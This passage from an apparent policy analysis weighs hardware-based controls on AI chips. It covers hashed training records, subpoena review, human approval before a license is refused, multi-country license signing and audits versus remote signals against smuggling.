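A better compromise would leave the detailed records with the owner. Ansari describes a proposal in which chips save snapshots of a model during training and calculate a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. The chips could send the hashes to a trusted server while the owner kept the snapshots. The same method could protect usage records. If officials later obtained the records, they could check them against the hashes to see whether the owner had changed anything.

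The government would then learn almost nothing about a company until it had a reason to ask. That is a serious drawback if the purpose is to discover training runs that nobody suspects. The hashes also can't show that the records were accurate when they were made, so this method would still need a trustworthy meter.

Limits on access would weaken Design A much less, since BIS needs only the yes-or-no answer. A rule could bar officials from using the answers for anything except export enforcement, and require a subpoena for the underlying measurements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a measurement can be very precise if the server is close to the chip. The server's operator should therefore discard the measurements soon after each check, keeping only those from failed checks as evidence.

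### Review before compliance

If owners kept the records, Commerce could let them challenge each subpoena before handing anything over. This would meet the main objection in *Patel* and, together with the limits on data, might bring Design B's search risk close to low. A challenge could delay an investigation by several weeks, but the hashes would stop the owner from quietly rewriting the records in the meantime.

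For Design A, one chance to challenge the program before it began would be enough, if owners could dispute individual results afterward. A longer review of each failed check would give smugglers time to move or resell the chips.

### A human decision before a shutdown

Design C would have a much lower due process risk if an official had to approve every refusal to renew a license. The official would warn the owner, consider any reply and record the reasons. In the earlier example of a million chips checked daily, a system with one false alarm per 10,000 checks would flag about 110 chips a day, including ten that smugglers had moved. If each case took an hour, BIS would need about 14 full-time officials, or one or two if the rate were one false alarm per million checks.

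This safeguard works only if the license renews by default while the official decides. Otherwise the chip would stop working while its case was pending, and the human decision would mean little. Renewal by default lets a smuggler use a flagged chip for longer, possibly for months if the agency is understaffed. But a smuggler who didn't dare request a renewal would still lose the use of the chip when its license expired.

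The length of the license creates a similar tradeoff. A longer license gives the owner more warning and protects against outages, but it makes the system slower in an emergency. With a one-week license, the chip could keep running for up to a week after the agency refused to renew. Existing chips might be slower still. Petrie's 2024 paper estimates that they may have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licenses, and a chip that could record 100 over five years would need licenses lasting about 18 days. A retrofit might therefore be adequate against smuggling but do little to stop a dangerous training run.

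### Who signs the licenses

Foreign governments might find Design C more acceptable if the United States did not control it alone. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each license, so that a thief with one key could not keep chips running. But a chip needs the signatures to run, so if the United States and Malaysia both had to sign, either could shut it down by refusing.

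To prevent one country from shutting down another's chips, the system would have to accept a license from either country. Malaysia, for example, could then keep a data center running when the United States wanted it stopped. That might reduce the risk abroad from high to medium, but the United States would give up most of the enforcement power that Design C was meant to provide. China would be even less likely to accept a system in which it could not issue licenses, and the United States would be very unlikely to give it that power.

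### Audits or signals

Letting owners choose between audits and signals would weaken a manufacturer's speech claim. It would also let owners with data centers in Singapore or disconnected chips comply with Design A, and might make the checks more acceptable abroad. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections and delay-based checks as equally effective, but consider only inspections invasive. Some owners may still prefer an inspection they can supervise to firmware they can't examine.

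However, smugglers would choose whichever method they found easier to fool. A chip moved the day after an annual audit could also go unnoticed for almost a year, while a daily signal would fail the next day. Quarterly audits would reduce the gap to three months but require four times as many visits. BIS would also need more auditors, and it has no system yet for accrediting private ones.

Random timing would make audits harder to fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a test that would also help, in which the inspector turns on a sample of the chips and has them prove their identity with their secret keys. A replica with a copied serial number would fail. The chips would not need an internet connection, and the owner would not have to let a remote server contact them for the rest of the year.
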